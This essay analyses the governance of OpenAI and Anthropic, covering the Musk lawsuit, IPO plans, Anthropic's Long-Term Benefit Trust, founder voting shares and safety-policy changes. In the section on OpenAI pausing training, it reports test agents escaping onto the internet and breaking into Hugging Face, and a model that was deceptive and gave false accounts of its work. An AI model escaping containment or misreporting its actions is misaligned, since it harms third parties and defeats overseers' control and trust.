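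Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the finding confirmed the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that the only question was when. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026), but Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had suggested it would be difficult to win.

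The verdict shows that a mission is hard to enforce in court when a company changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of trouble may have little to complain about, but by the time there is clear proof, it may be too late to sue. This makes it more important that the attorneys general keep watching OpenAI, because few others could bring such a case.

### OpenAI's planned stock-market listing

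The structure agreed in October 2025 was still in place at the beginning of December 2026, but OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public. On the day OpenAI completed the restructuring, Altman called a listing "the most likely path", given how much capital the company would need (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In September 2026 he said a listing would not happen before 2027 and called that autumn an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

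By 1 December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime it was trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

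Selling shares would not by itself weaken the Foundation's control, which comes from its special shares, not the size of its stake. Raising $20 billion at that valuation would reduce the stake only from 26% to about 25.6%, leaving aside the warrant. A listing would let many more shareholders sue over the directors' balancing duty, as Anthropic's listing did.

A listing could affect the Foundation's judgment more than its legal power. At a company valuation of $1.25 trillion, its 26% stake is worth $325 billion, which is meant to fund its charitable work. Under the profit cap, the nonprofit would have gained from the business only after investors had received their full return. Its stake now rises and falls with the company's value, and after a listing those changes would be public every day. If its safety committee halted a profitable model and the share price fell by 10%, the Foundation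 would lose more than $30 billion that it could have given away.

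## Who can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Halting a profitable model could cost the OpenAI Foundation billions of dollars. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in Anthropic, so they would lose nothing if their decision lowered the share price. But others might be able to overrule them. From the start, Anthropic let a large enough group of other people change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent, and it did not publish the full terms for three years.

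### How the Trust works

The Trust owns one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove directors. The share carries no right to profits and, as Lichtenberg notes, does not expire. The Trust held 1,000 of these shares until Anthropic combined them into one on 17 September 2026.

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than particular people, so someone else has to be able to enforce it. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough can each enforce the trust.

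Anthropic wrote in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the Trust should help ensure that management "responsibly balances" the company's goals as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Trustees therefore have to consider profit as well as the mission. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

Trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing explicitly denies them authority over strategy and daily management. Their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

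Anthropic also has to warn the Trust before it takes certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a description of the company by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples: handing over a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else, and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The warning doesn't give the Trust a veto, but it gives trustees time to ask their directors to object, or to replace directors who won't.

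The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. loops warned that unpublished rules might limit the trustees' choice of successors. Weinberg and Pau reported that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That is much less than the value of the shares an ordinary director might hold, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits, but it could still make a trustee reluctant to risk losing the job.

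Under Anthropic's charter, the Trust would gain the last of its board seats, and so reach its full power, on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

### Why its designers allowed an override

Morley teaches at Yale Law School, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also advised Anthropic on its share sale. All three were defending their own work. They say Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors make money.

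The Trust was a "modest experiment" in the sense that it left most of the ordinary company in place. The board still supervises management, directors chosen by the Trust owe the same duties as the others, and the Trust was to gain its power gradually.

Anthropic let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' agreement, mainly because nobody had run a company this way before. In its 2023 account, the company described these provisions as a "failsafe" and expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The required supermajorities would rise as the Trust gained power, because Anthropic would by then have more experience and less need to adjust the design, and more would be at stake.

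Morley and colleagues gave another reason, to protect stockholders from the trustees. Trustees who elect their own successors could entrench themselves, and no voter could remove them. Less than three weeks after their article appeared, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and nearly destroyed the company. An investor who had watched that would probably have insisted on some way to overrule Anthropic's trustees.

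A provision that protects stockholders from bad trustees can also be used against good ones. Suppose directors chosen by the trustees delay a profitable model because they think it is dangerous. Stockholders who disagree will say that the trustees have made a mistake, and the override is meant to correct trustees' mistakes. Some writers on AI governance still think an override is desirable, but how much it weakens the Trust depends on who has to agree to use it.

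### Zach Stein-Perlman's criticism

In its 2023 account, Anthropic did not disclose how large a supermajority was needed to overrule the Trust. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who had looked into OpenAI's profit caps, focused on this omission in AI Lab Watch's 2024 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

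A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have held enough of the company to reach the majority required for the override, which critics came to call a "kill switch". They might never have needed to use it, because trustees who know that stockholders can abolish the Trust may avoid provoking them. Outsiders would see only that the Trust never disagreed with anyone.

Stein-Perlman also found the secrecy suspicious, because he could think of no serious harm to Anthropic from publishing the percentages unless they would make the Trust look weak. Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing supports this kind of suspicion. However, start-up lawyers often keep investor agreements private out of habit, so his inference was reasonable but not conclusive.

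### What the 2024 charter showed

The trust agreement was private, but Delaware gives copies of company charters to anyone who asks. Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on AI Lab Watch. He also shared the documents in an online folder, where Willison (2026) later found that Anthropic's original purpose in 2021 was to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

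The charter let stockholders approve a change to the Trust's powers in either of two ways. The first required approval from each of three groups: the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock (sold in Anthropic's first funding round), and the holders of other voting preferred stock, mostly later investors. The second counted all general votes together. Both became harder a year after the Trust reached its full power.

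| | Until one year after full power | From then on |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, counted separately | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred | Majority | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred | Majority | At least 75% |
| Or all general votes, counted together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Non-voting preferred stock didn't count towards any of these figures, and the Trust's own shares didn't count towards the last row.

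To see who could have met these conditions, suppose there were 100 general votes: 14 for the seven founders, 16 for employees and other holders of common stock, 10 for Series A investors, and 60 for later investors. Two votes per founder roughly matches later reports that Dario Amodei owned about 2% and that the founders' stakes were similar.

Under the early rules, the separate count needed four of the seven founders (8 votes), just over 5 Series A votes and just over 30 votes from later investors. That is little more than 43 votes out of 100, less than a simple majority, although Anthropic had spoken of "supermajorities". The change would have had enough support even if all the employees, three founders and almost half the investors had objected.

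After the thresholds rose, the same route needed 12 votes from six founders, 5 Series A votes and 45 votes from later investors, or 62 in total.

Investors who wanted to act without the founders had to use the other route. At first they would have needed 75 of the 86 votes that the founders did not hold, or 87% of them. After the thresholds rose, they would have needed 85 of the 86. On these figures, investors could hardly have overruled the Trust against the founders' wishes.

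Series A holders had their own say in the separate count, which probably helped the mission because Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, led that round. Amazon and Google may have had less influence than Stein-Perlman feared, since non-voting stock did not count and both companies now hold non-voting shares.

The charter also required approval from 75% of the board, which means four directors on a five-member board. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree to weaken the Trust. Anthropic could have helped its reputation by publicizing this strong protection.

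*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* put the higher thresholds in force by 24 May 2028 at the latest, with the exact date depending on the fundraising condition. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. If its board had formally recognised the first $6 billion by then, the Trust reached full power by July 2025 and the higher thresholds applied by July 2026, a few months before the company went public.

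### The agreement that stayed private

Stockholders can weaken a trust of this kind by changing either the company's charter, which sets the powers of the Trust's share, or the trust agreement, which determines who the trustees are, what they must do with the share and when the Trust ends. Stein-Perlman had found the conditions for changing the charter, but the trust agreement might have been easier to change.

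In October 2026, loops read the charter as Anthropic had amended it the previous month and found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the Trust. Those shareholders could turn the Trust's share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the Trust and the approval of supermajorities of several classes of shares. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust had to be in the trust agreement.

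Anthropic may have removed the route that Stein-Perlman described, or the thresholds he cited may always have applied in addition to the Trust's consent. The second explanation is plausible because Delaware law ordinarily gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter change that would damage its rights. If it is correct, the charter was never the weak point, and critics were right to keep asking for the trust agreement.

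loops wanted Anthropic to publish a second document as well. The charter referred to a "Voting Agreement" that the Trust seemed to have joined, and an agreement of that kind could in principle oblige the trustees to elect particular directors.

### Empty seats

There is no sign that anyone has ever used the override. Vacancies have weakened the Trust more visibly.

According to press reports in 2023, the trustees were to choose their first director that autumn. Their choice, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, did not join the board until May 2024. By then Christiano and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, had both left the Trust. The next new trustee, Richard Fontaine, joined in June 2025, so two of the five places had been empty for more than a year.

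The directors the Trust chose did eventually form a majority of the board, but only for about five weeks, if the list from loops is right. It names Kreps, Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis. Liddell is on the list by elimination, because Anthropic never announced who had appointed him. The majority began when Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026 and ended when Kreps resigned on 22 May.

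Nobody had replaced Kreps by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Amodei was one of the stockholders' three. So for at least four and a half months, the Trust's directors could have lost a vote even if all three voted together.

In September Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting shares for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The change also needs approval from the board, which had a vacant seat at the time. The trustees had the power to fill the seat but didn't do so while the company was rewriting its structure, and this kind of neglect is a form of decoupling. Nothing suggests that anyone kept the seat empty on purpose, and the Trust's directors may have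 supported the change.

The Trust was short of members too. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined it. In August he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which reduced the Trust to three people. Trustees who know that the company might hire them have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Cuéllar may have been independent-minded during his seven months as a trustee, but a required gap between the two jobs would remove the doubt.

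*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the next appointment in October. Stubbs joined Ben Bernanke, the Trust's chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, and Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat was still empty. Unlike Christiano, none of the four made a career in AI safety research, which helps explain why Mowshowitz sees the Trust as a body for good governance rather than safety.

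Anthropic has publicly answered doubts about the trustees by saying they have no reason to favour investors or executives. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, and the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. This addresses the trustees' motives fairly well, but until the stock-market filing that autumn, the company had said much less about what they could do if others decided to overrule them.

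### Who votes on what since the share sale

The sale closed on 20 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about 7% of the company. At the time, the company had five kinds of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes, one per share | Yes |
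| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share gives the founders control of almost every shareholder decision, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't reduce its 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic told investors in the filing that Class A holders generally won't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

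The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree, so four of the seven can control general votes. If there is no majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and public shareholders in effect decide. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, the Trust would still choose a majority of the board, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest.

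Lichtenberg reported that the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but the Class F share would preserve their control even if they gave away 98%. The founders may also keep the right to vote some of the shares they donate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

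The Trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it appears, because the founders will probably have a say over one of the four through a board committee. The Trust can freely fill the other three, and the founders can fill three. The remaining director is likely to be someone both sides accept, and would decide a dispute between them.

Even so, the founders can't change the charter alone, because Delaware law requires a company's board to approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it. The founders have enough votes to drop Anthropic's PBC status, for example, unless the charter requires more than a simple majority. But if the Trust's four directors all opposed the proposal, they could stop it from reaching a shareholder vote.

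### Who can end the Trust now?

Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust together. Parts of the prospectus fit this reading. On the prospectus's cover, Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally" has authority over its directors, which implies exceptions. Anthropic also created the employees' Class E stock, which carries a vote "only on certain limited matters". Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections. Requiring an employee vote would make sense, because it would keep the founders from abolishing the Trust by themselves.

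But the cover does not set out the vote that would end the Trust, and Mowshowitz states the conclusion in a list of takeaways without giving a threshold, so this reading is plausible but unconfirmed. Important details are missing, including whether employees would decide by a simple majority or a much larger one, whether the board would have to approve first, and whether ordinary shareholders would have a vote.

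The last of these could change the answer. If Anthropic had kept a rule requiring approval by 85% of general votes, the founders would have 50.1% from their special share but would still need about 70% of the Class A votes. Outside investors could then protect the Trust by voting no. If the founders and employees have enough votes by themselves, those investors have no say.

The documents that could settle the matter are now public. Rijo counted 33 exhibits attached to the October filing, including five charter and bylaw documents, the trust agreement and the founders' agreement (Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2). The charter documents should show which matters the employees vote on, and the trust agreement should show how the Trust can end.

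Other exhibits include an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Rijo's inventory doesn't list the Voting Agreement by name. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets that affect Google's funding.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is also public, and ends with a commentary by the Trust. The company plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware's PBC law requires. The commentary gives the trustees a regular chance to publish any objections.

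Publishing the trust agreement removes the easiest evidence for a charge of governance-washing, but it does not fully excuse the delay. Anthropic drew attention to the Trust for three years while keeping the agreement private, and published the terms when it wanted public investors to buy shares. Until then, employees who joined because of the Trust and legislators who heard about it could not check how strong it was.

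### From investors to insiders

Stein-Perlman worried in 2024 that investors who cared about profit would overrule trustees who cared about safety. In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) relayed the same concern from Harvard Law School. The terms of the share sale largely resolve this concern, because public shareholders can't outvote the founders and the investors who used to elect a director no longer do. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, investors have also lost their role in it.

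Anthropic justified giving the founders this power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing, Reuters reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Without special shares, they would have owned about a tenth of the company, and its other owners might prefer faster growth. A hostile majority could then have replaced the directors the Trust doesn't choose, refused to support the Trust's plans and perhaps tried to abolish it. The founders' control makes this nearly impossible while they stay united. Their pledges also reduce their gain from a higher share price, although the fifth that each would keep was worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

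On this view, the founders protect the mission by leading the company while they are there, and the Trust takes over as they leave. Mowshowitz also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. This arrangement would make sense if the main danger came from outside investors.

But mission guardians are also supposed to protect a company from its own managers. Even without pressure from shareholders, Amodei and the other founders might release a model too early because they believe Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful rivals, or because they have worked on the model for a year and trust it. An outside trustee is most useful against such errors, but on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could end the Trust if the staff agreed.

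Employees might refuse to overrule the Trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But an employee vote is a weak defence for trustees in a dispute with popular founders, as the staff revolt at OpenAI suggests. Anthropic's staff also work for the founders and own stock whose value could depend on the outcome. Employees who join a competitor, even in protest, lose their Class E votes and with them any say over the Trust.

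The old arrangement was somewhat similar. Under the 2024 charter, investors could hardly act without the founders, but the founders also needed investors. The investors wanted profits, so they were unlikely to defend the Trust for the mission's sake, but some might still have refused to help remove an independent check on the founders' management. If employees have replaced investors in this role, the founders now need the consent of people they hire and lead.

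Investors have kept some influence that does not depend on votes. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has agreed to lend it money for the rent, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google can still provide another $10 billion under an agreement with conditions, some of which concern Anthropic's revenue. If trustees delayed a major product and revenue fell, the company might lose access to money it had planned to spend on computing power, and the founders' special share would not help it get that money.

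Suppose the trustees are convinced that a new model is dangerous and the founders want to release it. The trustees ask their four directors to vote against the release. If all four agree, the board can stop it, and can dismiss Amodei as chief executive if he refuses to comply. If the director whom the founders helped choose sides with the founders, the release goes ahead. The trustees could then try to replace that director, but the founders' committee would have to accept the replacement. If the trustees did replace the director, the founders could ask the employees to end the Trust, assuming Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly. Outside shareholders could sell their stock but would have no decisive vote at any stage.

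## Have these structures changed what the companies do?

No dispute of this kind has become public at Anthropic. As far as outsiders know, neither the Trust nor OpenAI's safety committee has blocked a model's release, so any effect the structures have had must be on other decisions.

A fair test of a structure starts with a decision that went against the company's commercial interests, because no company needs a special structure to do what is profitable. The next step is to ask whether the same executives would have made the same decision at an ordinary company. If so, they deserve the credit, and the structure may not help once they leave or change their minds. Similarly, a broken safety promise counts against the structure only if the people charged with protecting the mission had a chance to object.

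The test can miss real effects. Managers may drop a plan because they expect trustees to oppose it, and cautious people may join a company because of its structure. But if guardians often change what executives do, some cases should become public. The clearest case is still the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, which staff and investors reversed within days.

### Who decides whether to release a model?

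At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for each powerful model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, management can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees management's decisions. The attorneys general wrote the committee's power to halt releases into their October 2025 terms, but the committee could already delay them. OpenAI (2025) said in February 2025 that the committee could hold a model back until safety concerns were resolved.

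Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on a release. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the prospectus does describe a process in which a team checks before every release whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay it, restrict access to it or withhold it. A board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight.

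Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the report is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They tell the board and the Trust after deciding.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
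|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Company experts, who draft the Risk Report |
| Who decides | Altman or someone he designates | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can stop a release | The Foundation's safety committee | The board, through its general authority over management |
| When guardians must approve | No general requirement known | When a Risk Report relies heavily on comparison with other developers |
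| Publicly known blocks by guardians | None | None |

The approval rule in the table requires both the board and the Trust to approve the report when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This gives the trustees real power over the argument that a company in a race is most likely to abuse. But executives choose which argument to make. If they conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the trustees' approval, although the trustees can ask for an outside review of the report.

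The Trust's approval right also comes from a company policy, which the board can change after consulting the trustees. Risk Reports don't accompany every release. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't require the Trust to approve that analysis. Sharma asks how management, the board and the Trust would settle a disagreement, and the published rules barely cover this.

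### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Defenders' best example of a costly decision is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei announced the refusal himself. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the dispute was still unresolved in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

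The contract was worth up to $200 million. That is less than half of 1% of the $47 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at its May 2026 pace, a figure from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The designation was a much bigger risk, because companies that sell to the military might have stopped using Claude, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The decision passes the first part of the test because Anthropic's leaders accepted a serious commercial risk that they could have avoided by giving way.

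The decision is much harder to trace to the company's structure. Public accounts of the dispute don't describe the Trust as playing a part. Directors chosen by the Trust did not become a majority of the board until April, two months later, so they could not have forced the refusal on unwilling colleagues. They may have supported or encouraged it, but the chief executive evidently wanted to refuse anyway. Since no one in charge was trying to accept the Pentagon's terms, the episode can't show whether the Trust would have stopped such an attempt.

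PBC status may have helped a little. Axios wrote that the dispute had arguably brought that status to investors' attention. Directors of a PBC also have slightly more legal protection if they turn down government business for ethical reasons. But an ordinary board would probably have been safe too, since courts rarely second-guess such decisions. Google had no mission-bound structure when it decided in 2018 not to renew its military AI contract.

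A defender could reply that the structure worked earlier, by attracting the people who made the decision. Someone who joins a company because it promises to put humanity first may be more willing to lose a contract, and more likely to quit if the company gives in. This reply fits Dorff's argument that the PBC form reinforces sincere intentions. The reply is plausible, but Anthropic's founders held strong views about AI safety before they created the Trust, and those views could explain both the Trust and the refusal.

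### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

OpenAI's best examples came after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) described a weekend-long attack of more than 17,000 actions, which Hugging Face reported to law enforcement. OpenAI staff had decided how to test the models, how closely to supervise them, and how soon to resume after a partial fix. The campaign pointed out that in 2025 the nonprofit kept full control over exactly these decisions, and argued that it must answer for them.

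The break-in shows that the committee's formal authority did not lead the company to contain its models properly. It doesn't prove that the committee was negligent, since no committee can supervise every test. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for preparing for catastrophic risks that same month, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

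In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework committed the company to pause development at that level while it worked out safeguards. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI gave the model this rating because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

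The pause is good evidence that a written commitment can change what a company does. OpenAI set a threshold in advance, and when its model reached it, the company did what it had said it would do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing load from the new safeguards at 20% during development. But the commitment was in a company policy that management applies, and an ordinary company could adopt the same policy. OpenAI said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in but admitted that the incident had made them more urgent, and an ordinary company would have felt that pressure too.

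The second decision came at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant to run ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and to handle harder tasks with less human help. In tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on telling users about its work.

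OpenAI does not seem to have done this for show. It confirmed the story only after the Wall Street Journal broke it, shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. The cost is hard to estimate but was probably moderate, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

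It isn't publicly known who made the decision. Under the framework, the decision belongs to Altman or someone he designates, and Jain gave the reasons. Stanciuc's report doesn't mention the Foundation or its safety committee. The committee may have insisted on the delay in private, or management may have acted because it knew the committee would insist. But OpenAI's executives also had ordinary reasons to hold the model back. Programmers don't want a coding tool that lies about its work, and another incident so soon after Hugging Face could have hurt OpenAI with customers, investors and governments. European law was also a pressure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses serious risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies regardless of a developer's corporate form.

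One possible link to the structure is Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September, less than three weeks before the news broke. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over three years, that humanity would catastrophically lose control of AI. He worried that current training could motivate AI agents to cover their tracks, which is close to what the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found. The dates alone are not enough to credit him with the decision, and he asked the public not to take such things on trust, writing that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

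By that standard, OpenAI deserves some credit for both decisions, but the Foundation can't yet claim much of it. The committee could easily change this by briefly and publicly stating, after each major release, whether it reviewed the model and whether it asked for changes.

### Anthropic loosens its safety policy

Critics have a strong example of their own in the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to keeping the risks from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

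Anthropic gives competition as its reason, arguing that if one careful developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Critics who say that Anthropic loosened its commitments under competitive pressure can cite the policy itself, where the company gives more or less that explanation, rather than infer it from the timing.

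Anthropic also replaced the policy at an awkward time. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) had announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research that would have triggered extra requirements, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company had made smaller retreats before. In May 2025, for example, it narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, a change it described as minor.

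*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about who could stop Anthropic's next training run, compares the old policy to a mast that the company tied itself to and then untied itself from. That is mostly fair, since readers can now rely less on the company to stop, but the new version also lets them learn more about its risks. Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports that explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these reports let the company signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Anthropic also has to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them.

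Anthropic retained one firm promise to delay. It will hold back if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise would matter if one company pulled far ahead, but it would rarely apply in a close race, because Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that its rivals were far behind.

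Under the current policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic says the policy's governance commitments are similar to those in the previous version. The trustees therefore probably saw the rewritten policy before it took effect. Their advice is not public, and no trustee is known to have objected. The Trust's directors were still a minority on the board, so they could have been outvoted, but the trustees could have resigned or spoken out.

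The trustees may have agreed with the change. The argument about careless rivals is respectable, and trustees who accept a good argument are doing their job. But if management persuades trustees to accept a relaxed commitment, the public gets the same result as it would from a company with no trustees. The trustees could at least have published their reasoning, so that outsiders could check whether they had pressed management on it.

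Anthropic refused the Pentagon and dropped its unilateral safety commitment in the same month, with the same legal structure and trustees. The refusal protected the mission despite serious consequences for the company, while dropping the commitment made the company's promises easier to keep. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic's leaders thought some military uses were wrong and also thought that falling behind less careful rivals would be bad for the world. The structure left them free to act on both beliefs.

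The best sign of the Trust's influence came two months later, in version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April. It let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and it required the company to brief the Trust regularly. Fifteen days earlier, directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of the board. The trustees may have used their stronger position to ask for these powers, or Anthropic may have planned the change all along. Either way, the powers are useful, because a trustee with no background in AI safety needs independent experts to judge a technical report. But granting them was a small concession, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the Trust asked for a large one.

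### Slowing down only if everyone does

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and other industry leaders called for AI companies to slow development. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus the following month and concluded that the company would not slow down alone. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the other steps had to be industry-wide. Mowshowitz also found that the prospectus played down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and that the core of its business plan was to use AI to build better AI.

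The argument for acting together, which Anthropic also gave for changing its policy, is a strong one. A long pause by one company might only give another the lead. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all accept it, none will slow down until a government or an agreement makes them. A structure meant to put the mission first adds little if the company will slow down only when its competitors do.

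Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, agrees that the world needs national and international coordination, but he argues that leading developers have "a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation", including by slowing development where necessary. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that developers can manage at least a short delay. Anthropic also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its policy doesn't cover, and it clarified in April that the policy leaves it free to do so. Outsiders can't hold the company to this statement of intent.

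Sharma suggests judging such statements by whether the company has named who can order a pause, set aside enough money to get through it, and decided what happens to managers who ignore it. He also proposes an exercise in which the finance chief, before approving any launch, works out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay.

Anthropic does well on funding, at least for a short delay. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had about $131 billion on hand before its share sale and $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even if a delay wiped out a whole quarter's revenue, the loss would be about an eighth of that cash. A long pause would be harder to fund because the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Anthropic does less well on naming who can order a pause over the chief executive's objection, for the reasons Frazier and Sharma give.

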